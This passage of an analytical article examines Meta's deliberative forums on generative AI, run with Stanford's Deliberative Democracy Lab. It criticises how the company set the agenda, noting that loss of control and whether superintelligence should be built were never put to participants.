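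Meta says it holds the forums to learn from people who use its technologies and to inform its products and policies. It contrasted the method with ordinary user surveys in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), its June 2023 announcement of the first AI forum. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, adds that the forums focus on principles so that they can guide long-term decisions as the technology changes.

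The commercial purpose is clearer in the announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the event would improve "product market fit" by showing companies what users wanted from agents, and would help build trust with users. A company can learn a lot about its products this way, but it has less reason to ask whether the public would rather it didn't build a more powerful system at all.

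According to Democracy Technologies, Meta's generative AI team, its governance team and the Stanford lab chose the topics together in 2023. Meta therefore had a more direct role than DeepMind had in the jury it funded, where the RSA says its own researchers wrote the question. Meta's published criteria require a topic to be significant, difficult and broad enough to have several possible solutions. Loss of control would arguably meet all three, so the criteria don't explain its absence. Meta may have wanted advice on products it was about to release.

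Canning Malkin, who studies citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that agenda-setting raises the question of "who ultimately has power". She was talking about governments when she said that organisers limit a deliberation before they select the participants, but the same objection applies to companies. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) later examined projects commissioned by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

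Aviv Ovadya, an advocate of deliberative democracy who had seen Meta's process from the inside, was more enthusiastic. In a 2023 article excerpted by The Living Library, Ovadya called the forums a valuable demonstration that people in many countries could deliberate together. But Ovadya argued that the process would need to be more open and give participants "greater power and agency" to be truly democratic.

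In the Democracy Technologies article, Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, replied to the related criticism that Meta hadn't promised in advance to act on the results and that some participants were unsure why it was consulting them. Rose called this "a fair question" and said it was understandable that people wanted proof of the company's commitment. The article doesn't quote Rose on whether participants should help choose the questions.

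Meta and the Stanford lab have since responded to criticism in other ways, promising to publish more about how the results affect Meta's decisions, hold calls with past participants and support outside research. These changes could make it easier to see what Meta does with people's views, and the research might reveal what participants said in their groups, but none of the changes would let participants add a proposal.

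The choice of questions matters more when a company applies the answers to a different subject. On its page about the 2024 forum, updated in March 2026, Meta says the results broadly suggest that the public in the five countries supports its vision of personalised AI. It then refers to "personal superintelligence on the horizon" and calls the consultation an important step towards understanding people's views on the path to developing this technology. Superintelligence is the kind of AI that Bostrom warned about in 2014. Forum participants had considered what an agent should remember and when it should ask a question. None of the 19 proposals in CDDRL's summary is about whether companies should build superintelligence or how to keep it under control.
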